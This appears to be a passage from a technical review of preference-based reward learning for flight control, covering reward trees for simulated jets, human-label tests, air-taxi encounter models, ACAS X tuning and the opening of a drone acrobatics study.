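The dynamics model consists of several neural networks (five in the jet work), each trained on a different sample of the data. Each network predicts a range of possible next states to allow for randomness in the system. Where the networks' outputs differ, the data are probably too sparse for a reliable prediction.

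To choose an action, the jet controller draws 20 random sequences of ten actions and predicts what would happen in each. It scores the predicted flights with the reward tree and keeps the best five. It then shifts its sampling distribution halfway towards those five and draws again. After ten rounds, it carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again.

Ten actions cover about ten seconds, half of a Follow or Chase exercise. The controller cannot account for later benefits, such as those of lining up early for a landing 15 seconds away, unless the tree already rewards the intermediate steps. Narrowing the search too fast also limits learning, because the controller then flies only manoeuvres that the current tree scores highly, and the rater never sees others that might be better.

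Planning suits preference learning because new labels change what the controller should aim for but not how the aircraft flies. Bewley and colleagues trained the dynamics model in advance on 100,000 steps of simulated flight with random controls, or nearly 28 hours. It predicted later flights accurately enough that they never had to update it. They attribute this to the particular dynamics of their simulator. A real jet couldn't be flown at random for 28 hours, and a model trained on ordinary flying might predict badly near a stall.

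Chua and colleagues found that PETS matched the final performance of leading methods that don't use a dynamics model on several benchmarks, with far less data. On a simulated running robot, it needed an eighth as much data as soft actor-critic, one of those methods. The difference was larger in the jet simulator, where soft actor-critic needed about 50,000 flights on Follow to match what PETS achieved in 200. Soft actor-critic took 9 hours of computing, compared with 25 to 60 minutes for PETS. With soft actor-critic, a human rater would have spent more than a working day, mostly waiting for the next batch of comparisons.

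### The earlier tests with people

Unlike the jet studies, Bewley and Lecue's work used human labels. They tested reward trees on four simple tasks. In Pendulum, the controller swings a pole upright and balances it. In LunarLander, it lands a small craft gently on a pad. In FoodLava, it steers a dot through a maze, away from "lava" and towards "food". In RoboCar, it drives a four-wheeled car around obstacles to a goal.

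In an online survey, 62 people each compared ten pairs of trajectories per task. They watched looping videos side by side and rated each pair from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning the two were equally good. The videos came from controllers training on each task's usual hand-written reward, which participants never saw.

On Pendulum and LunarLander, controllers trained on people's labels earned almost as much of the usual reward as those trained on an oracle's labels. On FoodLava and RoboCar, the controllers trained on people's labels did not learn the task properly. Participants ranked these two tasks as the hardest to judge.

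In FoodLava, the tree gave a high reward to the entire top third of the maze, although the food occupied only one corner. Most recorded trajectories that reached the top third had gone on to the food, so the formula credited both stages equally. The trained controller got through most of the maze, but continuing to the food earned it no higher reward. Researchers call this causal confusion, where the reward function rewards something that accompanies success as if it were success.

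The same problem is easy to see in RoboCar's eight-leaf tree. The tree sensibly gave its highest reward, 0.613 per step, for being very close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting position. The car always started facing right, and goals on that side were easier to reach, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The tree even gave 0.254 per step for facing away from the goal when the car was inside the corridor but far from the goal.

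Two late training runs show the consequences. In one, the car spent 104 of its 200 steps close to the goal and had a learned return of about 63. In the other, it drove straight ahead for all 200 steps with the goal behind it and still had a learned return of about 51. Both runs were in the top 10% by learned reward. An engineer could have found the fault by reading the tree before training began, and fixed it by varying the car's starting direction in the recordings.

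Bewley and Lecue also collected labels during training, with one of them doing the labelling. They first stopped labelling after 100 attempts at each task. The controllers soon scored well on the learned reward, but their true performance then declined. In LunarLander, the tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, so the craft hit the ground too fast. When they instead spread about 600 labels over 190 attempts, the new tree penalised fast descents and the landings became softer. FoodLava also improved when they spread the labels over 300 attempts.

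Each condition had only one run, and the rater had helped design the method, so this is weak evidence about how ordinary raters would do. But the result agrees with what Christiano and colleagues found in Pong, where labels collected only at the start of training could not correct later behaviour.

None of the trees learned from people contained a rule about an action, such as how hard an engine was firing. Bewley and Lecue cite other research suggesting that people teach in terms of states, but they are wary of generalising. The survey videos may also have made actions hard to judge. If pilots labelled jet replays, the trees learned from their labels might leave out thrust because it was hard to judge, even if the pilots cared about it.

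A more basic concern is that the method assumes a rater mentally adds up the quality of every moment. Bewley and Lecue acknowledge that this assumption has little psychological support and is used mainly for mathematical convenience. People tend to remember the most intense moments and the end. They also judge what nearly happened or what would have happened next. A pilot might reject a trajectory because the jet was about to hit a hillside when the recording stopped. A reward tree can learn this only if the features capture the danger, for example as a steep descent at low altitude.

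### Training the whole tree at once

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, avoid the four separate stages by making the rules soft. Instead of sending a moment left or right, each rule gives a probability of going left:

P(left) = σ(b × (weighted sum of the inputs + constant))

Here σ turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and b sets how sharp the rule is. The reward is the average of the leaf rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. If a tree has one rule, with a left leaf worth 1 and a right leaf worth 0, and P(left) is 0.8, the reward is 0.8. A small change to the weights changes the reward slightly, so the software can adjust the rules and leaf rewards together to reduce the Bradley–Terry log-loss.

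This approach also works directly on images, without anyone having to define features. But each rule can combine all the inputs, so "is the altitude below 50?" might become a test of a weighted sum of altitude, roll, speed and 27 other features. Bewley and colleagues rejected such trees for this reason. They already had 30 named features, so they had little need for a method that works on images.

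The soft average also makes the reward hard to read, because every leaf contributes to it. Kalra and Brown can get a readable reward by following only the most probable path. On simple tasks, this worked about as well as the average or slightly worse. On two Atari games, the results were mixed, and neither version matched a neural network on a measure that discounts the best and worst runs.

Their clearest example of why readability matters is CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track. A synthetic oracle labelled recordings of random behaviour, in which the pole nearly always fell before the cart reached the edge. The resulting tree had clear rules about the pole's angle but none about the limits of the track. Following the most probable path, the controller still got the maximum score of 200 from the usual starting position. Starting at the edge of the track,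 it scored 7.7, compared with 172 for a controller trained on the true reward.

A neural-network reward failed the same test, with a score of 20.7. The researchers discovered that problem only by training a controller and moving its starting position, whereas a reader could see beforehand that the tree lacked the rule. For a jet, the missing rule might be an altitude limit that the recorded flights never approached. A reader would notice the omission only if they knew the limit should be there.

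Larger trees are harder to check. Kalra and Brown found it difficult to interpret a tree with four levels of rules and 16 leaves, although its inputs were images of handwritten digits rather than named measurements.

People can also supply some of the explanation. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters choose a trajectory and tag the reason, such as safety, smoothness or predictability. The reward model then learns to predict both the choice and the tag. The tags are similar to the feature questions that Basu and colleagues asked drivers, but tags can name qualities that nobody has written a formula for. For example, a pilot could tag a trajectory as smooth without deciding which roll rate is too high.

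## Fast-jet handling: what the simulated trials showed

Bewley and colleagues ran the learning process ten times on each of the three jet tasks, with 200 flights and 1,000 preference labels per run. They compared two versions of the reward tree against a neural network, the usual form for a learned reward. In every case, the same planner flew the jet, and the software picked pairs of flights in the same way and updated the reward after every flight. The oracles made no mistakes in these main trials and picked at random only when two flights tied.

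### How much performance the learned rewards lost

The headline measure is the oracle regret ratio:

ratio = (return using the oracle's reward − return using the learned reward) / (return using the oracle's reward − return with random controls)

All three returns are averages under the oracle's formula. A ratio of 0 means the learned reward produced flying as good as the true reward did, and a ratio of 1 means the flying was no better than random.

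Suppose that on Chase a controller using the oracle's reward averages −500 and random controls average −3,000. A ratio of 0.04 then corresponds to an average of −600. The lost 100 points could come from spending one second below the altitude limit in every flight, or from staying 5 units too far from the target throughout. The ratio is the same in both cases, though the difference would matter to a pilot. Because random flying does very badly on all three tasks, the ratio can be small even when there is a noticeable difference in handling.

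The table gives the median of the ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, splits chosen by prediction errors | Tree, splits chosen by similar returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The network had the best median on every task. Trees came fairly close on Chase and Land when the software chose each split by counting wrongly predicted preferences. Trees built with the older test, which groups moments from flights with similar returns, had a worse median on every task and more than double the regret on Follow and Chase.

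The trees trailed the network by the most on Follow, which has the simplest oracle, probably because its penalty changes smoothly. The gap between the network and the better tree shrinks from 0.120 on Follow to 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land, as the oracles gain more terms and sharp limits. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may fall less far behind networks when the true reward is complicated, but they want further experiments before relying on this. The three tasks also differ in length, starting conditions and what the other aircraft does, any of which could explain the trend.

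Some of the ratios are negative, which means that a controller using the learned reward earned more of the oracle's reward than one using the oracle's own formula. The network's ratio on Chase was negative in at least half of its runs.

A negative ratio is possible because the planner doesn't always find the best flight. It looks only ten seconds ahead and tries a limited number of action sequences. Bewley and colleagues think a learned reward may sometimes guide this search better than the true one, for example by penalising the jet as soon as it starts to fall behind its target. The oracle's formula is still the standard for good flying, so a negative ratio doesn't mean that the software has found a better one.

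### Better at matching labels, worse at flying

On Follow and Land, the better trees got fewer of the preference labels wrong than the networks did, but the resulting jets flew worse. This mismatch arose partly because the errors were counted on the same labels the software had used to build the rewards. The trees' splits are chosen to minimise this error count, while the networks are trained to minimise log-loss.

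Matching labels also differs from guiding a planner. A label depends only on which of two complete flights has the higher return, but a planner needs a reward that distinguishes between the next moves it could make.

A tree with a single rule might give a high reward within 50 units of the target and a low one beyond. If one flight spends 15 seconds inside that distance and another spends 5, the tree correctly predicts that the oracle prefers the first. But if the jet is too far away to get within 50 units in the next ten seconds, every plan scores the same, and the scores give the planner no basis for turning towards the target. A smooth penalty on distance would favour whichever plan got closest.

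Bewley and colleagues also tested the rewards on flights not used in training. They produced 200 per task by giving the planner the oracle's reward and varying how much it searched, so that some flights were nearly ideal and others barely better than random. Although the trees had done better on the training labels, the networks matched the oracle's ranking of these new flights slightly better than the trees in some cases and about equally well in others.

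Even agreement with the oracle on new flights did not perfectly predict how well a learned reward would work. In their earlier paper, Bewley and colleagues compared all 30 learned rewards for each task. Those whose rankings differed more from the oracle's tended to produce worse flying, but there were exceptions. So an engineer who chose between two learned rewards only by how well they predicted pilots' choices could end up with the worse controller.

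### What the flights looked like

With real pilots there would be no true formula from which to calculate a regret ratio, so Bewley and colleagues also inspected the flying by eye. They plotted 500 flights from the best run of each method on each task.

On Follow, the jet using the better tree made a single banked turn, then straightened up, turning slightly earlier than it did with the oracle's reward. It flew almost the same way with the network's reward, although the regret ratios differed. On Land, the jet using the better tree descended gradually and usually kept its pitch close to zero, but its roll varied more than with the oracle's reward. The older splitting test produced more visible faults. On Follow, some jets never reached the right position, and on Land they came down later and less smoothly.

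On Chase, the better tree's jet dropped below the altitude limit of 50 in eight of the 500 flights (1.6%). Each flight lasts about 20 seconds, which makes roughly one breach per 21 minutes of flying. The researchers don't give a comparable count for the oracle's reward, so it isn't clear how many of these breaches were due to the tree and how many to the planner.

The earlier paper describes the jet as keeping "narrowly above" the limit. The oracle's formula encourages this because it penalises an altitude of 49 heavily and an altitude of 51 not at all. The tree learned this rule as intended, but the rule leaves the jet very little margin for error. A pilot chasing an erratic aircraft near the ground would probably want more room.

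These plots also show the best of ten runs. The researchers picked the one with the lowest regret ratio, which required the oracle's formula. A team working with pilots would need another way to choose, such as asking the pilots to compare the finished controllers.

### Reading the Chase tree

The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves and a slightly negative regret ratio. Its upper rules use only distance and altitude. They appear with their numbers in a conference abstract by Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, *Reward Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

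| Distance to the target | Altitude | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Below 43.3 | 50.2 or higher | 3.17 |
| Below 43.3 | Below 50.2 | 0.94 |
| 43.3 to 73.0 | 50.0 or higher | 2.47 |
| 73.0 to 95.4 | 50.0 or higher | 2.22 |
| 43.3 to 95.4 | Below 50.0 | 0.76 |
| 95.4 or more | Any | 1.72 |

A reader can work out most of the task from this table without seeing the oracle's formula. The jet should get close to its target and must not fly below about 50. The software found that limit almost exactly, in two separate places, from labels that recorded only which whole flight was better.

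The table also shows that the tree has no minimum distance. The oracle's ideal distance is 20, but the lowest distance in any of the tree's rules is 43.3, so no distance rule separates 5 units from 20 or 40. A pilot reading the tree would notice this at once and worry about a collision.

Bewley and colleagues suggest that too few of the labelled comparisons may have depended on this difference, and they propose choosing the pairs of flights more actively. The averages printed on the tree imply that the jet spent only about a third of its recorded time within 43.3 units.

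The regret ratio did not reveal that the tree lacked a rule for the ideal distance. The jet using the tree scored slightly better than the one using the oracle's formula, which includes that distance. Perhaps the jet rarely got close enough to an erratic target for the missing rule to matter. If it later had to follow a slow aircraft in a straight line, the same tree could let it fly much too close.

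Altitude is also only partly covered, since none of the upper rules uses it when the jet is at least 95.4 units from its target. Bewley and colleagues found that one of the 17 leaves mixes ordinary moments with several that the oracle scores far lower, and they suggest that another altitude rule could separate them.

The tree uses all four of the oracle's features, mostly in sensible ways. For example, it gives higher rewards when the jet's nose points closer to the target. But it also uses features absent from the oracle's formula, including closing speed, which happened to correlate with good flights. This is a mild case of causal confusion. Penalising a growing distance probably helps a jet that is lagging behind, but it would be the wrong incentive for a jet that is already too close.

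One leaf of the tree contains only a single second of flight, when the jet was more than 73 units from its target. That second came from the eighth-best of the 200 trajectories, and the tree scores it by the quality of the whole flight. An engineer can find this mistake and remove the leaf, but in a neural network the same mistake would be spread over thousands of parameters.

The tree's rewards had a correlation of 0.90 with the oracle's across the recorded moments, even though the tree's reward function set no minimum distance. Reading the rules revealed more about how the jet might misbehave than the correlation or the regret ratio did.

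### Explaining a score to a trainee

The tree can also explain a score second by second. Bewley and colleagues show this with one of the rare flights that broke the altitude limit. The flight's 20 seconds fall into four of the tree's leaves. The reward rises in steps over the first 16 seconds as the jet closes to a distance of between 43.3 and 73 units, then drops sharply when the jet's altitude falls below 50.

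The software turns this into a short text listing which rules applied at each moment and how they changed the reward. A trainee pilot would learn that the approach was good and the final descent was the problem. The text only explains why the tree gave that score, so if one of the tree's rules is wrong, the explanation could be clear and still mislead the trainee. The researchers suggest trainees as possible users but did not test the explanations with any.

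### From one low reward to 49 comparisons

Flying close to the target but below an altitude of 50.2 earns only 0.94 per step, while flying at the same distance at a safe altitude earns 3.17. The leaf with the low reward contains 30 of the 4,000 seconds of recorded flight, taken from four trajectories. Its reward is low because the software had estimated all four of those flights to be poor.

The engineer can also trace those estimates back to the oracle's choices. The labels include 49 comparisons between a flight that entered the low-altitude leaf and one that stayed out of it and visited the neighbouring safe leaf. The oracle preferred the second flight in all 49.

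Flight 28 beat both flight 18 and flight 48. In two other comparisons, the winner had a rather poor estimated return but still beat a flight that had gone too low. Those two results are more informative because they are harder to explain by saying that the winner was better in every respect.

The 49 labels show that flights with a low-altitude moment lost, but they don't establish the cause, because a jet that dives too low may also have rolled heavily or lost sight of its target. In this trial, anyone can check the oracle's formula and confirm that low altitude carries a large penalty. If a pilot had provided the labels, the engineer would have to replay some of the 49 pairs and ask the pilot about them. The tree would shorten that discussion by identifying which pairs to replay.

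### Fewer, noisier and short-sighted answers

A pilot would give fewer labels than an oracle and would make mistakes. Bewley and colleagues tested the effects of these differences by changing one condition at a time, with five runs for each setting.

Going beyond 1,000 labels or 200 flights brought little benefit, and cutting either number to a quarter caused no major loss. Watching two 20-second flights one after the other takes 40 seconds, so 1,000 comparisons would take a pilot about 11 hours, even with no time to think or rest. With 250 comparisons, the viewing time falls to under three hours. The researchers did not cut both numbers at once, though, so the result for fewer flights still relied on 1,000 labels.

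Mistakes were simulated by raising beta in the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the oracle sometimes choose the worse flight. Both trees and networks tolerated an error rate of up to about 20% before performance dropped significantly. This is encouraging for work with people, who also make mistakes, but the simulated errors were of a kind that is easy to tolerate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, most mistakes happen when two flights are almost equally good, so a wrong answer does little harm. The mistakes are also random, so other answers tend to cancel them out.

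A pilot's departures from the formula might be consistent rather than random. A pilot who never notices harsh use of thrust in replays, for example, will make the same mistake in every comparison. More labels would then raise the software's confidence in the wrong reward.

The researchers tested one consistent bias, a tendency to judge a flight mainly by how it ended. They simulated this by giving earlier moments progressively less weight in the oracle's return. For example, if each second counts for 90% as much as the next, the first second of a 20-second flight has 14% of the weight of the last. Trees and networks both held up well under this bias too.

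Networks still did better than trees in most of these tests, but the gap usually narrowed as conditions got harder, except in ranking new flights when the oracle made errors. Bewley and colleagues conclude that trees are at least as robust as networks and perhaps slightly more so. The first claim is a fair reading of the results, but five runs per setting provide only weak evidence that trees are more robust.

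### What is missing without pilots

Every label in these trials came from one of the researchers' three formulas, and no pilot judged the finished flights. The results therefore don't show that the trees' rules describe how a fast-jet pilot flies or what a pilot would approve of.

The formulas also made the task easier than it would be with pilots. Each used only quantities from the list of 30 features, so the tree always had the features it needed to find the right answer. A pilot may care about something that isn't on the list, such as whether the jet could still get away if the target turns. The oracles also added up rewards moment by moment, as the learning method assumes. Pilots may not do this, so the software could fail with them in ways these tests would not reveal.

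*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that tests with real people are essential, citing research in which preference-learning methods gave different results with people than with simulated teachers. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), one person's choices between drone flights agreed with a hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties. If pilots disagreed with the jet oracles that often, a tree that matched an oracle perfectly would still be a poor model of the pilots' judgement.

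In 2022, Bewley and colleagues planned to test the method with real human preferences on aircraft handling, and in 2023 they still listed this as future work. The abstract of Bewley's 2024 thesis mentions human feedback only on four benchmark tasks and describes the aircraft work separately. As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have used pilots' comparisons to train a jet controller.

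The closest later work, *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses pilots differently. Cilan, Demir and colleagues at Turkish Aerospace, which makes the Hurjet trainer, trained controllers to fly simulated F-16 and Hurjet aircraft through loops, barrel rolls and other aerobatic manoeuvres. They recorded a test pilot flying each manoeuvre in a simulator and rewarded the controller for matching the pilot's roll, yaw, flight-path angle and speed at every moment. They also penalised abrupt control movements.

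For each of the four quantities, the reward is 1 / (1 + scaled error), so a perfect match scores 1 and a scaled error of 1 scores 0.5. The researchers set the weights by hand for each manoeuvre. This approach avoids having to define good flying in general, but the pilot has to demonstrate the manoeuvre exactly as the controller should fly it. Cilan and colleagues therefore also drew up idealised versions without the pilot's small irregularities. The resulting flights were smoother but seemed less human. A trainee might learn more from the smoother loop, while the irregular one might be more useful in a planning exercise that needs realistic opponents.

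Cilan and colleagues say that test pilots helped evaluate the controllers and that the controllers' flying can match a professional's. They report no ratings, so readers can't tell how many pilots took part, what the pilots compared or whether they had reservations.

*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes two simulated F-16s that learned from a hand-written reward to fight two others at long range. Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots watched recordings of the flights and recognised tactics from their own training, such as mutual support. Their reaction is weak evidence about handling, because the software only chose a heading and speed about every five seconds and the aircraft stayed at a constant altitude.

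The same researchers also trained neural networks to copy a pilot's control movements in a low-level attack, using 30 recordings of one Brazilian Air Force pilot. The best network explained 97% of the variation in pitch, roll and throttle commands when it had full information about the aircraft's motion, and 67% when it had only seven basic instrument readings. These networks are closer to a model of a pilot's handling than anything in the jet preference trials. But the scores measure how well a network predicts the pilot's next command in a recorded flight, not how well it would fly the aircraft, which is also a weakness of open-loop tests of road planners.

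Bewley and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward function to each expert. If real experts do supply labels for the preference method, this could show whether they share a standard of good handling. Suppose one pilot's tree puts the altitude limit at 50 and another's puts it at 200. A tree fitted to their combined labels might have a limit that neither pilot would choose, while separate trees would show where they disagree. The pilots could then discuss why, and each could fly against or watch the controller trained on the other's answers.

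## Air-taxi landings tuned to an expert's sense of realism

Engineers who test collision-avoidance systems want simulated aircraft that fly like real ones, whereas the jet researchers wanted software that flies well. For aircraft already in service, these engineers can use recorded flights. No such recordings existed for air taxis in 2019, so *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) proposed asking an expert which simulated landings look more realistic. A³ by Airbus, where Le Bihan worked, supported the research.

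### Why a safety test needs realistic traffic

A collision-avoidance system warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, tells them how to manoeuvre. Real collisions are too rare to show how well a system works, so engineers simulate huge numbers of close encounters with and without it. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the standard safety measure:

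risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry, cuts collision risk in simulation by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of roughly 0.12) if one of the two aircraft has it.

The simulated aircraft come from an encounter model, which describes statistically how aircraft behave near one another. If the simulated aircraft fly more predictably than real ones, the risk ratio may be too optimistic. The model for conventional aircraft therefore draws on nine months of American radar data, with almost 400,000 encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airspace Encounter Models Overview* lists operational data as a requirement for such models, and no air-taxi model could meet that requirement in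 2019.

Katz and colleagues modelled the air taxi separately from the aircraft it might meet. This let them use existing models for the other aircraft, but it also means their air taxi never reacts to traffic. They tested the method on landings.

### The simulated air taxi

The state consists of altitude (50 possible values), vertical rate (4), ground speed (15) and the previous action (16), which gives 48,000 states. Each of the 16 actions combines one of four vertical accelerations with one of four horizontal ones. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so there are no gusts of wind.

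The state doesn't include the landing pad's position or any sideways movement, so the model can represent how steeply and how fast an air taxi descends, but not whether it lines up with the pad.

| Term in the reward function | What it applies to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Landing reward | Completing the landing | 10,000 |
| Backwards penalty | Flying backwards | −0.1 |
| Jerk penalty | Changes in acceleration | Learned |
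| Ground-speed penalty | Speed below 50 feet | Learned |
| Acceleration penalty | Acceleration | Learned |

The penalty for speed near the ground depends on speed divided by altitude, up to a cap. The penalty for a given speed is eight times as large at 5 feet as at 40 feet, which encourages a soft landing. The three learned weights are positive and add up to 1, so the expert's answers determine only the relative importance of each kind of roughness.

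Once it has a set of weights, the software calculates the value of every action in every state:

value of an action = its immediate reward + value of the best action in the next state

It starts with rough values and applies this rule repeatedly until they barely change. The policy then picks the action with the highest value. The software has to run this calculation twice for each question, so the researchers kept the number of states small.

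### Comparing whole policies

The expert compares two policies, each shown as a set of landings, whereas most raters in the earlier studies compared two trajectories. The software picks two plausible but clearly different sets of weights, as in Katz's later driving study, and works out the best policy for each. It then simulates landings under both policies from the same randomly chosen starting states and plots the two sets of landings side by side. The expert chooses the set that looks more realistic.

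An encounter model has to be realistic across a wide range of situations. Suppose two policies land almost identically from a slow approach, but from a fast approach the first brakes steadily and the second brakes hard just above the ground. Comparing sets of landings from varied starting states would probably reveal this difference, which a comparison of two slow approaches would miss. But the expert can still give only one answer, even if one policy seems more realistic at high speed and the other at low speed.

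Totalling the rewards would also penalise landings just for taking longer, so the software puts the average reward of each set into the Bradley–Terry model.

Katz and colleagues fixed the landing reward because they already knew that the air taxi should land. If the software had to learn this, it could waste questions on policies that never land the air taxi. The researchers added the fixed penalty for flying backwards after early tests in which the air taxi slowed so much that it went into reverse.

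### Forty questions, but no expert

In the reported trials, a synthetic oracle rather than an expert answered every question, calculating its answers from hidden weights that Katz and colleagues had chosen. The software's estimate settled close to those weights after about 40 questions. An alternative method, which looked for questions that split the remaining possibilities in half, approached them more slowly.

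The researchers estimate that answering 40 questions would take an expert roughly 15 minutes. Each question took just under 15 seconds to generate, so up to 10 of those minutes would be spent waiting. That leaves about eight seconds per question to study two sets of landings and choose one, which seems short for a careful judgement. The problem was also small, since the weights add up to 1 and the software only had to find two of them.

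Human error was simulated by having the oracle answer a random share of the questions wrongly. An error rate of 10% did little harm. At 20%, learning was noticeably slower, but the estimate still came close to the hidden weights after about 40 questions. At 30%, the estimate no longer approached them. Errors were as likely on easy questions as on hard ones. This made the test harsher than the jet trials, where simulated errors fell mostly on questions whose options were nearly tied.

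Random errors also don't represent an expert who is consistently wrong about how air taxis will fly, which is a serious possibility when the aircraft are not yet in service. For example, a helicopter pilot might expect air taxis to land like helicopters, and the software would learn that expectation even if it were wrong.

Katz and colleagues conclude that engineers can use an expert's preferences to generate realistic trajectories, but nobody judged whether the landings in these trials were realistic.

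The public air-taxi model appears to work differently. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Technical Documentation*, it samples features of a trajectory, then solves an optimisation problem to find the aircraft's position at each moment. The description does not mention expert preferences. However, the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues still cites the 2019 study when recommending the use of expert knowledge for new aircraft that lack data.

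### From one best landing to a range of landings

A policy that always picks the best action produces the same landing every time from a given starting state. Real pilots and aircraft vary, so Katz and colleagues add randomness after learning the weights:

P(action) ∝ exp(lambda × value of the action)

Suppose there are only two actions and the better one is worth 1 point more. The air taxi picks the better action 99% of the time when lambda is 5, 73% when lambda is 1, and 52% when lambda is 0.1, which is close to chance.

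Lambda determines how varied the landings are, but the expert's answers don't affect it. The expert only sees landings without the added randomness. They could approve tidy landings, and the engineers could then test a collision-avoidance system against much more erratic ones. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest including the randomness in the questions.

### Realistic landings and good landings

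Real traffic includes rushed approaches and hard touchdowns that a skilled pilot would not approve of. An expert judging which of two sets of landings is more realistic may therefore want a few of these, even though they should be rejected if the question is which set is better. A collision-avoidance system also has to work when other pilots fly badly, so an encounter model made up entirely of good landings would be a poor test.

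Realism also depends on the mix of landings in a set. One hard touchdown in twenty landings may be realistic, but twenty hard touchdowns probably aren't. An expert comparing whole sets can judge the mix, but the reward function can't represent that judgement because it scores each landing separately and averages the scores. If a gentle landing scores 5 and a hard one scores 3, twenty gentle landings average 5, while nineteen gentle ones and one hard one average 4.9. No choice of weights can make the mixed set score higher than both a set of only gentle landings and a set of only hard ones.

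The three learned terms are also a strange way to define realism, since all of them penalise rough flying. They can capture how gently an expert expects air taxis to land, but not whether pilots will sometimes abandon an approach or hover while waiting for a pad.

The mathematics is the same whether the expert judges realism or quality. In a 2021 driving study, Katz and colleagues asked drivers which path they would prefer the car to follow. Realism labels and preference labels look alike, so anyone who reuses them needs to know which question the raters answered.

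The air-taxi method requires the expert to choose one of two sets of landings, even if both look absurd, and the software treats that choice as evidence about how air taxis fly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, annotators picked the most realistic of several simulated versions of the same traffic scene, but they could also report that none was realistic.

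Once air taxis fly regularly, engineers can check the expert's judgment of realism by comparing the model with recorded landings. This is an advantage of realism as a target, because recordings alone can't show whether a landing was good.

### What the developers of ACAS X asked real experts

Experts did answer this kind of question during the development of ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, though they judged quality rather than realism. ACAS X chooses its advice with a method similar to the air taxi's. Its reward function has a large penalty for a near collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilot or reversing earlier advice. If the penalty for alerts is too low, the system may prevent more simulated collisions but alert pilots so often that they stop trusting it.

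Lepird's (2015) MIT master's thesis, *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, describes how comparisons helped to set the balance. The developers adjusted eight penalties and measured each resulting design on twelve metrics of safety and suitability for everyday use. Each metric had a target, and a weighted sum combined the twelve scores into one number for the software to maximise. Testing a single design took 20 to 25 minutes on a large computing cluster, so the developers could not try every combination.

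The developers first set the twelve weights by intuition and ran the search for several weeks. They presented five of the best designs to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the European air-traffic research project SESAR, potential vendors and pilot associations. These groups said which designs they preferred, given their stake in the project, and commented on them. Lepird's software estimated new weights from the preferences but not the comments, and the search continued with the new weights.

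The thesis numbers the metrics instead of naming them, because the trade-offs were sensitive. The table shows the five metrics mentioned in the comments, plus metric 11. Lower results are better for the metrics that Lepird discusses.

| Metric | Experts' comment | Weight before | Weight after | Change in average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above expectations | 0.075 | 0.054 | Almost none |
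| 2 | Above expectations | 0.225 | 0.093 | Almost none |
| 3 | Should improve | 0.123 | 0.147 | −6% |
| 4 | Should improve | 0.035 | 0.059 | −8% |
| 11 | None | 0.100 | 0.050 | −90% |
| 12 | Should improve | 0.050 | 0.232 | −3% |

The new weights agree with the comments, which the software had not used. This is good evidence that the weights roughly reflect what the experts wanted. The improvement in the designs is harder to interpret, because the second search started where the first had stopped and some improvement was likely anyway. Lepird acknowledges that there was no comparison run with the old weights. Metric 11 changed the most even though its weight had halved, so the new weights don't explain all of the changes.

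Five designs also make only ten pairs, which is not much information for estimating twelve weights. The software started from the developers' intuitive weights, which probably still had a lot of influence on the result. It also pooled the answers, so the final weights don't show whether pilots and vendors wanted different things.

A smaller test, which did include a comparison run, used only two metrics, near collisions and alerts, with initial weights of 0.99 and 0.01. After 50 designs, an expert's comparisons changed the weights to 0.508 and 0.492. The weights apply to scores measured against each metric's target, so these values don't mean that the expert considered an alert almost as bad as a near collision. Lepird then ran 50 more designs with each set of weights. The search with the old weights concentrated too heavily on safety, while the one with the new weights found designs closer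 to the balance the expert wanted.

Lepird reports that the developers repeated the process several times, with dozens of experts contributing in all, and that the project's sponsors were satisfied with the balance in the later designs. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, the developers used scripted encounters as well as comparisons. They flew 279 of these encounters, and pilots gave important feedback about the alerts. A nine-month evaluation in flights across the United States then showed that the warnings about nearby traffic still needed changes.

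## Acrobatic drone flight learned from one person's choices

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, a study by Merk, Geles and colleagues at the University of Zurich, used one person's choices to train a drone's controller. By contrast, experts' choices in the ACAS X project adjusted a system that advises pilots. The Zurich study began in a simulator and ended with a real quadrotor, a four-rotor drone weighing 220 grams, whereas the jet trials had neither human labels nor a real aircraft.

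### The powerloop and the simulator

The main task was the powerloop, a vertical circle in which the drone is upside down at the top. Human pilots need many years of practice to fly such manoeuvres safely, according to Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, an earlier study from the same laboratory. They set a minimum speed for the loop:

speed > 1.1 × √(radius × g)

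Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Without the factor of 1.1, the formula gives the speed at which the drone would be in free fall at the top of the loop. For a loop with a radius of 1.5 metres, the minimum speed is 4.2 metres per second, and one circuit at that speed takes 2.2 seconds.

Kaufmann and colleagues had already flown powerloops with a real drone, but they calculated the path in advance, which preference learning doesn't require. They then trained a neural network to copy a controller that followed the path.

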